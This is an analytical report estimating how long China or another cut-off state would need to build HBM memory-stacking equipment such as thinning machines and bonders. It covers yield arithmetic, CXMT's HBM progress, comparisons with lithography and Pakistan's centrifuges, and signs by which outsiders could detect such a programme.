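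Early detection also saves material. A bonder that places 500 dies an hour for 20 hours a day makes 1,250 eight-layer stacks a day. If the factory discovers a fault only at the final test, two weeks later, the bonder may have repeated it in 17,500 stacks. If an inspection machine beside the bonder detects the fault within an hour, about 60 stacks are at risk.

A state cut off from foreign suppliers would need good inspection machines as well as bonders. It would probably have some inspection machines already, because ordinary electronics factories also use X-ray and acoustic microscopes. Machines that are fast and sharp enough to check every layer of an HBM stack are less common. A state without them could still make memory, but its yield would improve more slowly.

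### The arithmetic of stacking

If each bond succeeds with probability y, and one bad bond ruins the stack, a stack with n bonds succeeds with probability yⁿ. An eight-layer stack has eight bonds, because the lowest memory die also has to be bonded to the base chip.

Wang and colleagues of SemiAnalysis estimated in June 2026 that CXMT's packaging yield for eight-layer HBM3 was about 70%. If all the losses came from bonding, each bond succeeded with probability

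y = 0.70^(1/8) ≈ 0.956, or 95.6%.

At the same rate per bond, 59% of twelve-layer stacks and 49% of sixteen-layer stacks would work. The table compares this rate with others.

| Success per bond | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 51% | 37% | 26% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 59% | 49% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

This calculation assumes that every bond is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent, and that nobody can repair a stack. It also leaves out steps that happen once per stack, such as moulding and cutting the stacks apart. If these caused about half of the losses, the yield would fall more slowly with height, to about 64% at 12 layers and 59% at 16. It would also fall more slowly if failures tended to happen together, for example because one faulty heater ruined every bond in a stack.

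But taller stacks usually need thinner dies, which crack and warp more easily, so the success rate per bond is also likely to fall. The leading memory makers still struggle with cracked dies and heat in 12-layer HBM4, according to Wang and colleagues. TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) relays a Korean report that yields become a problem for conventional bonding at 16 layers and above. So the 59% and 49% figures are more likely to be too high than too low for CXMT, unless it improves its process first.

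### DRAM yield or stacking yield

CXMT seems to lose more memory before stacking than during it. In the SemiAnalysis model, only about 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass their tests on the wafer. Multiplying this by the 70% packaging yield gives an overall yield of about 25%.

The 35% counts only once, however many layers the stack has, because the manufacturer tests the dies first and stacks only the good ones. If it stacked them untested, only about one eight-layer stack in 4,400 would contain eight working dies.

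Suppose a wafer holds 600 dies. At a 35% DRAM yield, it provides 210 good ones, enough for 26 eight-layer stacks, of which about 18 survive packaging. Perfect packaging would raise that to 26. Raising the DRAM yield to 85%, which Wang and colleagues regard as the low end for a mature process of this generation, would give about 45 stacks even with the same packaging losses. CXMT would therefore gain much more from higher DRAM yields than from better bonders. The factory also needs fewer bonders when DRAM yields are low, because it has fewer good dies to stack.

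Yet Wang and colleagues also call stacking the major obstacle for CXMT's HBM. This seems hard to reconcile with their own figures, and elsewhere in the article they describe packaging as relatively more manageable because it faces fewer export controls. They may be thinking of taller stacks. If moving to 12 layers cut CXMT's success rate per bond from 95.6% to 92%, only 37% of the stacks would survive, and CXMT would lose nearly as much output in stacking as it does in making the DRAM. They may also expect the DRAM yield to improve faster, because CXMT can learn from making ordinary DRAM in huge quantities, while it has stacked very little.

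The two kinds of loss are also hard to separate. A weak die can pass its test on the wafer and then fail after grinding and heating, and the factory might count it as a packaging loss.

The newer yield figure is ambiguous. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two unnamed people for a yield of 20% to 30% on HBM3E, and defines yield as the share of chips produced that meet specifications. If this covers both DRAM and packaging, it is close to the SemiAnalysis estimate. If it covers only the stacking of good dies, each bond in an eight-layer stack succeeds only about 84% of the time, and stacking is by far the bigger problem. The first reading seems more likely, but SemiAnalysis modelled its figures from outside the company, and CXMT has not published its own.

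DRAM probably limits output more than stacking does at eight layers, but stacking could limit it just as much at 12. If so, immediately giving CXMT a fleet of perfect bonders would raise its output by less than half.

### CXMT's slow start with HBM

CXMT has repeatedly been late with HBM. In October 2025 it had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned to mass-produce the memory in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. By spring 2026 it had fallen behind. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that CXMT was still testing its HBM3 and had ordered only enough supplies to make samples. An industry source quoted there thought mass production in 2026 was unlikely.

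Outsiders disagree on how CXMT fills the gaps between its dies. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported in late 2025 that CXMT had chosen mass reflow with moulded underfill, SK hynix's method. Seven months later, Wang and colleagues still considered it debatable whether CXMT used that method or film. If CXMT switched methods or developed both, that could explain some of the delay, because its engineers would have had to redo most of the recipe.

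In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because its customers would want something more competitive by 2027. *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, in The Information, reported at the end of August that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, in Tom's Hardware, calls this risk production, meaning production before the product has passed all its tests. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors, and could use it in products in 2027 if the tests went well. The Investor pointed out that none of the three companies had publicly confirmed this.

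In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months. They said CXMT had sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, one of them with changes meant to improve the yield, so CXMT was probably still changing the design while customers were testing it. In tests, its performance was closer to SK hynix's HBM3 than to SK hynix's HBM3E. CXMT had started developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so this took two years or more.

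SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022. The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026) cites industry officials who put CXMT three to four years behind the Korean memory makers.

A state in a hurry might have moved faster than CXMT, which had good commercial reasons not to rush. Ordinary DRAM was extremely profitable in 2026, and a wafer of it yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 (2%) of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Its plans for the money from its share offering do not mention HBM, which Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, takes as a sign that ordinary memory comes first. Making so little HBM also gave CXMT's engineers fewer failed stacks to learn from.

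### The engineers who come with the machine

Hanmi's dispute with SK hynix shows how much a chipmaker can rely on the toolmaker's staff to run its bonders. Hanmi was SK hynix's only supplier of bonders from 2017 until late 2024. After SK hynix turned to Hanwha in March 2025, Hanmi raised its prices by 25% to 28%, began charging for previously free maintenance, and withdrew the roughly 60 engineers it had on the HBM line in Icheon, according to Korean reports collected in Wang's *The TC Bonder Drama* (2025). DIGITIMES called the withdrawal unprecedented for the chip-equipment industry.

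Tsai and Wang report in *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order* that the engineers went back in late May, after SK hynix placed a new order worth $30.7 million. It is unclear whether SK hynix's yield or output suffered while they were away. The company may have placed the order simply because it needed more bonders, and its own staff could presumably keep the existing ones running for a few weeks. The recall is therefore good evidence that Hanmi did a lot of the support work, but weaker evidence that SK hynix could not have managed without that help.

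Hanmi's staffing for this work is more telling. In September 2024 it had a team of more than 40 people for SK hynix alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Dedicated A/S Team for SK Hynix*. It later formed another team of more than 50 specialists for a single model, the TC Bonder 4, according to the same newspaper's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Silver Phoenix' TC Bonder Team Dedicated to HBM4 Production*. Their job includes maintaining and optimising the machines and answering customers' technical requests. Hanmi has also opened offices near SK hynix's factories in Icheon and Cheongju.

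A toolmaker's engineers can also learn from more than one factory. Hanmi sells to both SK hynix and Micron, so its staff see how the same kind of bonder behaves with both mass reflow and film. In 2025 Samsung, which was having trouble with its HBM3E yield, was reportedly considering working with Hanmi as one way to improve it. A Chinese toolmaker with one HBM customer would see fewer faults, and one with no HBM customers would have to guess at most of them.

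A state could put toolmakers and memory makers in the same building and order them to share everything, which rival companies are reluctant to do. This would help, but the state would still have to train dozens of people on machines that were still changing.

### When a poor yield is good enough

A company has to compare HBM with whatever else it could make from the same wafers, but a state that cannot buy HBM may care more about getting enough AI chips.

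At a 25% yield, CXMT must start with 2.8 times as many dies per good stack as SK hynix does at 70%. That is expensive, but Reuters reports that Chinese firms already pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels. CXMT decided to go ahead with HBM3E at these yields because its customers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

A state willing to pay could get a lot of memory this way. To equip a million AI processors a year with eight stacks each, at 18 good stacks per wafer, it would need about 37,000 wafers a month. That is roughly a tenth of the 350,000 a month that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be able to process by the end of 2026. Giving up that much ordinary DRAM would cost perhaps $3 to 4 billion a year in sales at early 2026 prices. About 30 bonders, each placing 500 dies an hour, could do the stacking. Even at a packaging yield of only 35%, about 60 bonders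 would be enough, though the state would also need twice as many wafers.

These figures assume that CXMT can match the SemiAnalysis yields in volume production, which it has yet to show. They also cover only eight-layer stacks, which hold less memory than the 12-layer stacks in many current AI processors.

A low yield is tolerable only if the factory can catch its bad stacks. A weak joint may pass the final test and break later, when the stack is already next to a processor and seven other stacks. If 2% of the stacks that pass go on to fail during or after assembly, about 15% of eight-stack processors will have at least one bad stack. At a 5% failure rate, about a third of the processors will. A state could withstand losing three-quarters of its memory dies, but losing a third of its finished processors would do much more harm, especially if it was also short of advanced processors.

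## How long replication takes

China would probably need about three years from December 2026 to build enough of its own thermocompression bonders to mass-produce HBM. Thinning machines would take about one year and die-to-wafer hybrid bonders about four. A state with good toolmakers but no bonder programme would probably need about five years for thermocompression bonders. These are this report's own rough estimates, because there seems to be no published forecast for any of these machines.

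"A large scale" here means 10 million twelve-layer stacks a year, enough for 1.25 million AI processors with eight stacks each. In the earlier examples, that output required about 40 thermocompression bonders and four thinning machines. The estimates cover only the machines and the stacking. They assume the state has enough working DRAM dies, and getting those may be harder for China.

### Newcomers with full access to suppliers

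Hanwha Semitech began developing a thermocompression bonder in 2020 and won its first order from SK hynix in March 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily. It started with advantages. Its first machine for placing components on circuit boards dates to 1989 and its first flip-chip bonder, which attaches chips face down, to 2009, according to its SEMI profile. It could also buy parts from anyone, and its customer was one of the world's best HBM makers.

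Orders grew quickly after that. The first was for 12 machines, at a total of 21 billion won, for lines making 12-layer HBM3E. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek to Launch 'Hybrid Bonder' Early Next Year* puts orders for 2025 at about 80.5 billion won, or roughly 46 machines at the same price per machine. Hanmi's chairman had predicted that Hanwha would get only small orders that fizzled out, so an incumbent's opinion isn't a very good guide to how a newcomer will do.

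Five years is a reasonable minimum for an ordinary company, but a state in a hurry might need less. Hanwha may have had a working machine long before it had a customer. SK hynix bought only from Hanmi until 2024 and may not have wanted a second supplier sooner, and Quick, the Changzhou company, probably built its prototype in one to two and a half years.

Intel and ASMPT are the other well-known case, though it is unclear when they started. In January 2022, Patel described a decade or more of joint development, which puts the start before 2012. Intel began using the machines in high-volume production in 2014, according to Garrou's chip-packaging column *IFTLE 247 ECTC part 3* (2015). ASMPT (2014) announced that August that its leading customer, almost certainly Intel, was using its process in high volume. So development took at least two years, and possibly much longer. Intel was also attaching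 single chips to substrates, which is easier than stacking a dozen thin ones.

Intel had nearly 300 bonders by early 2022, which works out to about 40 added a year since production began. The HBM example needs about 40 in total.

Smaller companies can build prototypes too, at least if they can buy good parts. DIGITIMES's *Micraft System Plus Unveils Proprietary Thermo-Compression Bonder*, a company press release from 2025, announces the first bonder from a Taiwanese maker of display equipment. Micraft claimed that the machine achieves an accuracy better than 1 micrometre with alignment optics from Zeiss, and that several chip companies had started qualifying it.

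Hybrid bonders have taken longer to reach production. Hanwha supplied its first one to customers in January 2022, according to The Investor, and finished a second version, accurate to 0.1 micrometres, four years later. Even then, Hanwha was still planning to enter the mass-production market, according to the Asia Business Daily. ASMPT had years of experience in thermocompression but chose to develop die-to-wafer hybrid bonding with EV Group, an Austrian specialist in bonding wafers. A newcomer would probably need several partners, since even a leading toolmaker with access to every supplier wanted one.

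### China's etching machines and lithography scanners

Etching is China's clearest success in chipmaking equipment. AMEC started in 2004 and had more than 8,800 etching and deposition chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). China's share of the world market for dry etching machines rose 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 11%, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. AMEC and Naura each had about 5%.

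An 11% share after 20 years is substantial in a market this large. CSET puts the market at about $18.5 billion in 2024, so even a 5% share was worth over $900 million, about twice annual world spending on HBM bonders in 2025. A state that wants 40 bonders only needs a company that can make a few dozen adequate machines, not one that can compete with the market leader.

The success didn't automatically carry over to bonding. CSET found that China lost market share in conventional packaging equipment, including bonders, between 2019 and 2024. The loss may partly reflect the boom in foreign HBM, which raised sales for Hanmi and its rivals. The data also end before Naura launched its hybrid bonder and Quick finished its prototype.

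Lithography has gone much more slowly. SMEE, China's main scanner maker for most of this period, started in 2002. Chinese companies are only now delivering immersion scanners, which print through a layer of water and are the most advanced type that Chinese chipmakers can legally buy. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had delivered five by late July 2026, and chip factories were testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The company reportedly plans to make about 20 in 2027.

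Scanners are far harder to build than bonders, but Chinese scanner makers also lacked willing customers. AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that SMEE had sold almost none of its older scanners. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics rather than factory engineers had tested the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker dared to run one. Export controls changed that, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began testing an immersion scanner from another Chinese company in September 2025.

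Packaging machines probably fall between these two cases, closer to etching. A bonder has no equivalent of a scanner's optics, and a factory can try it on spare dies without risking its main product. But bonder makers have had the same trouble getting a customer to rely on them.

### Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan's uranium programme is a useful comparison because it copied a foreign machine under pressure and then had to make thousands of copies run together. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the kind that nuclear weapons need. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) gives the main dates. Abdul Qadeer Khan left his job at a Dutch centrifuge contractor in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. He had his own laboratory by July 1976. In April 1978 the laboratory had working prototypes and produced its first enriched uranium, 28 months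 after he left the Netherlands.

Production took much longer. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that Khan claimed on television that the plant had reached 90% enrichment, enough for a weapon, by early 1983. But Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) describes serious start-up problems and reports that US intelligence dated highly enriched uranium to 1986. Khan had an obvious reason to claim the earlier date. The prototype took between a fifth and a third of the total time, depending on which date is right.

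Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme took that long with almost all of its work running in parallel. In Arab News' *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, Khan recalls buying equipment, making prototypes, setting up a pilot plant and drawing up plans for the main plant at the same time.

China in 2026 has far more industry than Pakistan had in the 1970s, and a fleet of 40 bonders is a much smaller project than a centrifuge plant, which both suggest that China would be faster. But Pakistan bought many of its components in Europe, so it was not really cut off. The comparison is therefore evidence that prototypes are the short part of such a programme, but it is weaker evidence of how many years the rest would take.

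Other centrifuge programmes suggest that a cutoff delays a capable state but does not stop it. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic machine without foreign help. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen of the twenty had done so, though controls forced states to spend time on troubleshooting.

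Libya, by contrast, received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and ordered components for another 10,000 in 2000, but gave up the programme in 2003. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya's own institutions seem to have held it back, because a state still has to know how to run a research programme. China clearly knows how, but a state that had only bought bonders might not.

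### An estimate for each stage

The table gives the number of months each stage might take a state that has experienced toolmakers but no programme for the machine. Each cell shows a low, central and high estimate.

| Stage | Thinning machine | Thermocompression bonder | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype | 12 / 24 / 36 | 12 / 24 / 36 | 18 / 36 / 48 |
| Customer samples | 3 / 6 / 9 | 3 / 6 / 12 | 6 / 9 / 12 |
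| Qualification | 9 / 18 / 24 | 9 / 18 / 36 | 12 / 24 / 48 |
| Manufacture of a fleet | 2 / 4 / 12 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 6 / 12 / 24 |
| Production ramp-up | 3 / 6 / 12 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 12 / 24 / 36 |
| Total, one stage after another | 29 / 58 / 93 | 36 / 72 / 132 | 54 / 105 / 168 |
| Total, building the fleet in parallel | 27 / 54 / 81 | 30 / 60 / 108 | 48 / 93 / 144 |

**Design and prototype.** Quick's one to two and a half years is the best evidence for thermocompression bonders, and Khan's figure of 28 months is similar. It is unclear when Hwatsing started work on its thinning machines, so the estimate for those is mostly a guess by analogy. Hwatsing had a head start because, according to CSET, its polishing technology goes back to research that began at Tsinghua University in 2000. A state without a good maker of polishers should expect to take closer to the high figure.

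**Customer samples.** Sampling can begin as soon as one machine works. Quick's annual report for 2025 covers both its finished prototype and its samples, which suggests the gap between them was short. But the many samples from PrecisioNext, the Dongguan maker of Loong, have not led to any announced production order.

**Qualification** is the most uncertain stage. Hwatsing took about two years to go from its first customer approvals to batch orders. For hybrid bonders, the best guide is SK hynix's validation of its 12-layer stack, which took two years or more. The low figures apply if the first design is basically sound, and the high ones if a major part needs redesigning.

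Hanmi supplied about 15 bonders within three months, but a newcomer would take longer to build a fleet of that size. Lin, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, estimates that Chinese toolmakers need almost a year to turn an order into revenue, against one or two quarters for foreign ones. Part of the difference comes from accounting, because foreign makers can count the revenue once a machine has left their country.

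The factory need not be large. Hwang, in *Hanmi Semiconductor to build new TC Bonder plant in Incheon*, reports that Hanmi will have 89,530 square metres of production space, enough for 2 trillion won of sales a year, or about 670 bonders at 3 billion won each. If space scales with output, a factory making 40 bonders a year would need about 5,400 square metres, less than a football pitch.

**Production ramp-up.** Samsung took six months to ramp up HBM4 production. A newcomer could hardly hope to be faster, so six months is the low estimate for thermocompression bonders. Hybrid bonding would take longer because any of half a dozen machines can cause a void.

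In the last row of the table, the state orders its fleet as soon as qualification begins. Building the fleet takes no longer than qualification in any column, so it would add nothing to the total. Ordering early would risk little money, because 40 bonders cost about $80 million at Hanmi's price and engineers could probably refit many of them if the design changed. Engineers can also improve the prototype during sampling. But a factory cannot finish qualifying a machine until the machine works reliably, and it cannot learn much about volume production until it starts producing in volume.

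### How much time China has left

China has already completed some of these stages. But if it lost access to foreign parts as well as whole machines, its toolmakers would have to replace those parts too. The table gives the months remaining from December 2026.

| Remaining work | Thinning machine | Thermocompression bonder | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification for HBM | 0 / 3 / 12 | 9 / 18 / 36 | 9 / 18 / 36 |
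| Replacing foreign parts | 0 / 3 / 12 | 0 / 6 / 18 | 0 / 6 / 18 |
| Production ramp-up | 3 / 6 / 12 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 12 / 24 / 36 |
| Total | 3 / 12 / 36 | 15 / 36 / 78 | 21 / 48 / 90 |
| More likely range | 6 months to 2 years | 2 to 5 years | 2½ to 6 years |

The thinning estimate is short because Hwatsing already has batch orders and can build up to six machines a month. The low figure assumes some of Hwatsing's machines are already thinning HBM wafers. Naura's batch orders shorten the hybrid bonding estimate less because its customers may be bonding only one layer. The table omits wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders because China probably already has good enough ones.

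The low total assumes that every stage goes well, and the high total assumes that every stage goes badly. If the stages are independent, good and bad luck will partly cancel out, and the combined difference from the central figure is the square root of the sum of the squared differences for each stage. For thermocompression bonders, the low end is √(9² + 6² + 6²) ≈ 12 months below the central figure and the high end is √(18² + 12² + 12²) ≈ 25 months above it, a range of about two to five years. The true range is probably somewhat wider because the stages aren't fully independent. A poor heater, for example, would slow both qualification and ramp-up.

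Two simple methods from the AI Futures Project's lithography forecast provide a check. One adds the time an earlier entrant needed to the date when China started. Hanwha needed five years to get its first order, plus perhaps a year to ramp up production. China's Quick probably started between late 2023 and the end of 2024, so at Hanwha's pace it would reach volume production around 2030.

The other method matches China's current machine to an older foreign one. Loong's bonder heats roughly as fast as Kulicke & Soffa's did in 2014 or 2015. Two or three years later, in 2017, Hanmi became SK hynix's only supplier, according to TrendForce. Adding the same gap to the 2025 date of Loong's samples gives 2027 or 2028. However, memory stacks were shorter in 2017, so bonding them was easier.

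The central estimate, the end of 2029, falls between the two results. This supports the estimate only slightly, because each method relies on one or two companies.

China would need both thinning machines and bonders to make HBM. It could develop them at the same time, so the total time would depend on whichever took longer, almost certainly the bonder. China could also pursue both kinds of bonding at once, in case one went unexpectedly well.

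### What would shorten or lengthen the estimate

How long replication takes depends most on the work done before a cutoff. China's earlier work is the main reason the central estimate for it to replicate thermocompression bonders is three years rather than five. A state that expected a ban could also qualify its machines while it could still buy foreign parts and ask foreign engineers for help. If Chinese memory makers began seriously testing domestic bonders in 2027 and a ban came in 2029, much of the time they still needed would have passed before the ban.

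The central estimates also assume that the government would order its memory makers to give domestic toolmakers real dies and time on their production lines. Recent experience suggests that cutoffs make chipmakers more willing to work with domestic suppliers. American suppliers provided about half of YMTC's equipment before US restrictions hit the company in 2022. It is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). CSET found that China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. The controls probably weren't the only cause, since Hwatsing's machines also had to be good enough. Without such pressure on customers, qualification could continue indefinitely.

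Comparing domestic machines with imported Hanmi bonders might save several months of qualification, and factories can keep making memory on imported machines while they wait for domestic ones. But imports do not shorten the time needed to build a new machine by much, and they could reduce the urgency of building one.

Accepting a low yield would shorten the ramp-up, perhaps from a year to six months. If the state was content with 60% of its stacks working, it could start volume production as soon as the process reached that level, though it would still have to finish the reliability tests.

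Losing foreign parts, by contrast, would add time. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) says that most parts of the new Chinese scanners are domestic, but that some critical ones still come from Japan and that late deliveries from local suppliers slowed production in 2026. SMEE claims that over 90% of the key components in its front-end scanners are now Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if that is right, the rest could delay a machine. Bonders have fewer parts than scanners and more potential suppliers, so six months seems a reasonable central allowance for the delay.

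Extra money would probably save less time than any of these. Bonder programmes are cheap, and China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its third phase, with lithography as an explicit target. Money would help mainly by paying for several teams. If three teams each had an independent 50% chance of qualifying a bonder within 18 months, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5%. In practice the teams would share suppliers, and probably one or two HBM customers, so the benefit would be smaller.

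AI could shorten some of the work, particularly writing control software and analysing faults. The AI Futures Project and The Substrate expect AI to help scanner makers in similar ways, and they call the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty. The estimates leave AI out because there seems to be no public evidence yet that it has shortened any stage of building a bonder. If AI helps a lot, the estimates will be too long. It would probably shorten design more than qualification, where machines have to run for months and AI can't speed up a 1,000-hour test.

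### What others have forecast

Most published figures for packaging machines are company targets. AMEC, for example, aims to cover 70% of packaging equipment types within five years, according to 박. Across all high-end chip equipment, it aims to cover more than 60% of types by expanding from 54 types to over 100. A company "covers" a type once it has a product to sell, so AMEC could meet its packaging target in 2031 even if its customers cannot make HBM with the machines.

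*China semiconductor crisis breeds opportunity* (2025), from the bank DBS, describes a Chinese plan to raise self-sufficiency across the whole chip industry from around 20% to between 50% and 60% by 2030. This average is of little use here because it could combine complete self-sufficiency in grinders with none in HBM bonders.

Forecasts for lithography are much more detailed and vary widely. In March 2026 Patel predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030. The AI Futures Project and The Substrate put large-scale commercial use of immersion scanners for 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s, and commercial EUV scanners in the late 2030s. In September the Swiss bank UBS expected high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years, and no EUV scanner within a decade.

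Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The AI Futures forecast was about large-scale commercial production, but ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the first domestic scanners as an embarrassment for the month-old forecast. Those scanners still needed testing and reportedly trailed ASML's in performance and reliability. The forecast could still be right, though UBS's estimate suggests that production will come sooner.

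An estimate based on ASML's history may be too long, because a follower can skip its predecessor's dead ends, such as the xenon that ASML tried in its EUV light source before it switched to tin. A bonder estimate based on Hanwha's history could be too long for the same reason. An outsider who sees the first Chinese bonder on an HBM line could instead underestimate the time, concluding that China no longer needs foreign bonders when most of the ramp-up is still ahead.

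## Signs that a state is building its own packaging machines

China's work on packaging machines is easy to see because many of its toolmakers are listed companies that publish their products, trials and finances. The early signs have already appeared, and the main one left to watch for is Chinese bonders moving into regular HBM production. A state starting from nothing would probably reveal its programme within a year or two if it worked openly. If it worked in secret, outsiders might notice nothing until a memory maker began testing the machines, at least two years in, or might miss the programme altogether.

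### The signs in order

The table shows when each sign would appear if a state that has toolmakers but no programme took five years, the central estimate, to build a thermocompression bonder. The months are rough guesses.

| Sign | Month when outsiders might see it | What it reveals | Could a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State funding and research calls | 0 to 12 | What the state wants | Yes |
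| Recruitment of bonding engineers | 3 to 18 | Which skills the programme lacks | Partly |
| Purchase of one foreign machine for study | 3 to 18 | A toolmaker is examining a rival's design | Yes, if a local factory already owns one |
| Purchases of precision parts | 6 to 24 | Someone is building a prototype | Mostly |
| Patents | From about 24 | What engineers were working on 18 months earlier | Yes |
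| Trade-show displays | From about 24 | The maker wants customers | Yes, easily |
| Customer trials | 24 to 48 | The machine works well enough to try | Partly |
| Procurement tenders | 30 to 54 | A factory is ready to buy | Yes |
| Falling imports of finished machines | 48 or later | Domestic machines may be replacing foreign ones | Not from the exporting countries |

Funding can be an early sign, because a research call can describe the machine a state wants before anyone has built it. But governments also support machines that already exist. In September 2024 China's industry ministry included chemical vapour deposition machines in a catalogue of new equipment to promote, according to a share-sale prospectus from the Shenyang toolmaker Piotech (拓荆科技, *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书*, 2025). Piotech had already been selling such machines for years. A bonder programme is also cheap enough for a state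 to fund from a company's general budget.

A job advertisement for someone who can peel 40-micrometre dies off tape is a much stronger sign than one for a motion-control engineer, since any machine maker might hire the latter. Employers can keep such details out of their advertisements, but a leading bonder maker would probably notice if several of its engineers left for the same country. Total staff numbers are of little use because they don't show what people work on. Piotech had 678 research staff in September 2025, but most of them presumably worked on deposition.

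A toolmaker that buys a foreign rival's bonder probably wants to study it, since it has no chips of its own to stack. A research institute's purchase is a weaker sign, because institutes also buy single machines for ordinary work. In China, a toolmaker could study a foreign bonder without buying one, by borrowing one of the Hanmi machines that local factories already have.

Orders for precision parts are small and easily mistaken for something else. They can also look more important than they are. Piotech's Delaware subsidiary probably buys very little, since its total assets in September 2025 were only about RMB 292,000 ($41,000), but its stated business of buying components and equipment sounds like a way around export controls.

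Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so an application filed in the sixth month of a programme would appear around the end of its second year. Counting a company's patents is not much use. Piotech's 1,918 applications by September 2025, for example, cover all its machines, not only those for packaging. Chinese law also allows the state to keep some patents secret.

**Trade shows.** Piotech exhibited equipment for stacking chips at a Chinese trade show in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026). Its wafer-to-wafer bonder was already in volume production, so the display came too late to be a useful warning. Launches are also very common. AMEC, which makes etching machines, presented several new machines around the time of the show, six months after launching four others.

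**Customer trials** are probably the best sign before volume production, because a memory maker has to supply its own dies and time on its production line. Trials take a while to show up in sales figures. Piotech often sends customers a trial machine first and counts the revenue only after they accept it, according to its 2025 annual report summary. In September 2025 it had RMB 4.65 billion of goods at customers' sites awaiting acceptance, more than its revenue for all of 2024. Outsiders can see this total, but not how many of the machines are bonders.

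**Tenders and orders.** Companies often announce orders, even small ones. DIGITIMES's *Chinese equipment maker wins first large-format PLP lithography order* (2026) reports a first commercial order for a Chinese machine that prints wiring for large chip packages, and ASMPT has announced an order for just fifteen machines. But Piotech sells through private negotiations as well as tenders, so a lack of tenders is weak evidence that a state isn't building its own machines.

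**Imports.** TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found in March that China's imports of chip equipment were still growing, but more slowly. It linked the slowdown to growing domestic capacity, but also described buyers adjusting to costs and export restrictions. A fall in bonder imports could have the same mixed causes, or follow a year of stockpiling. The fall would also be hard to see in total equipment figures, because forty HBM bonders cost about $80 million, or 0.16% of the $49.3 billion of chip equipment sold in mainland China in 2025. Hanmi's delivery records would be far more useful than those totals.

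### What the Piotech investment revealed

In September 2025 China's national chip fund agreed to invest in Piotech Jianke, Piotech's bonding subsidiary. The details come from 拓荆科技's *关于向控股子公司增资暨关联交易的公告* (2025), a notice to shareholders. An investment vehicle, Guotou Jixin, planned to pay up to RMB 450 million ($63 million) for 12.7% of the company and the right to nominate one of its three directors. Piotech planned to invest the same amount, about 60% of it by converting a loan into shares.

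TrendForce's *China's “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025) reported that 99.9% of Guotou Jixin's money came from the third phase of the national fund. Industry sources told TrendForce that the investment was the phase's first publicly disclosed project. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that Beijing saw bonding as a priority. The fund's first phase had spent only about 1% of its money on chip equipment.

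The investment was a late sign of the programme, coming five to seven years after the work began. Piotech says it started working on equipment for stacking chips in 2018, and the subsidiary dates from September 2020. The notice lists both wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer hybrid bonders among the products the subsidiary had already launched, and reports shipments to makers of memory, logic chips and image sensors.

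The notice gave less evidence of how well the machines worked. The subsidiary's revenue was RMB 97 million in 2024 but only RMB 1.1 million in the first half of 2025, and TrendForce described the business as still in its early stages. But the investors agreed to value it at RMB 2.5 billion before their investment, about 45 times its net assets. That valuation was based on forecasts of future profits, and could mean that large orders were coming or that a state investor didn't much mind what it paid. A fund linked to the chipmaker Hua Hong also planned to invest up to RMB 30 million, which suggests that at least one potential customer was interested.

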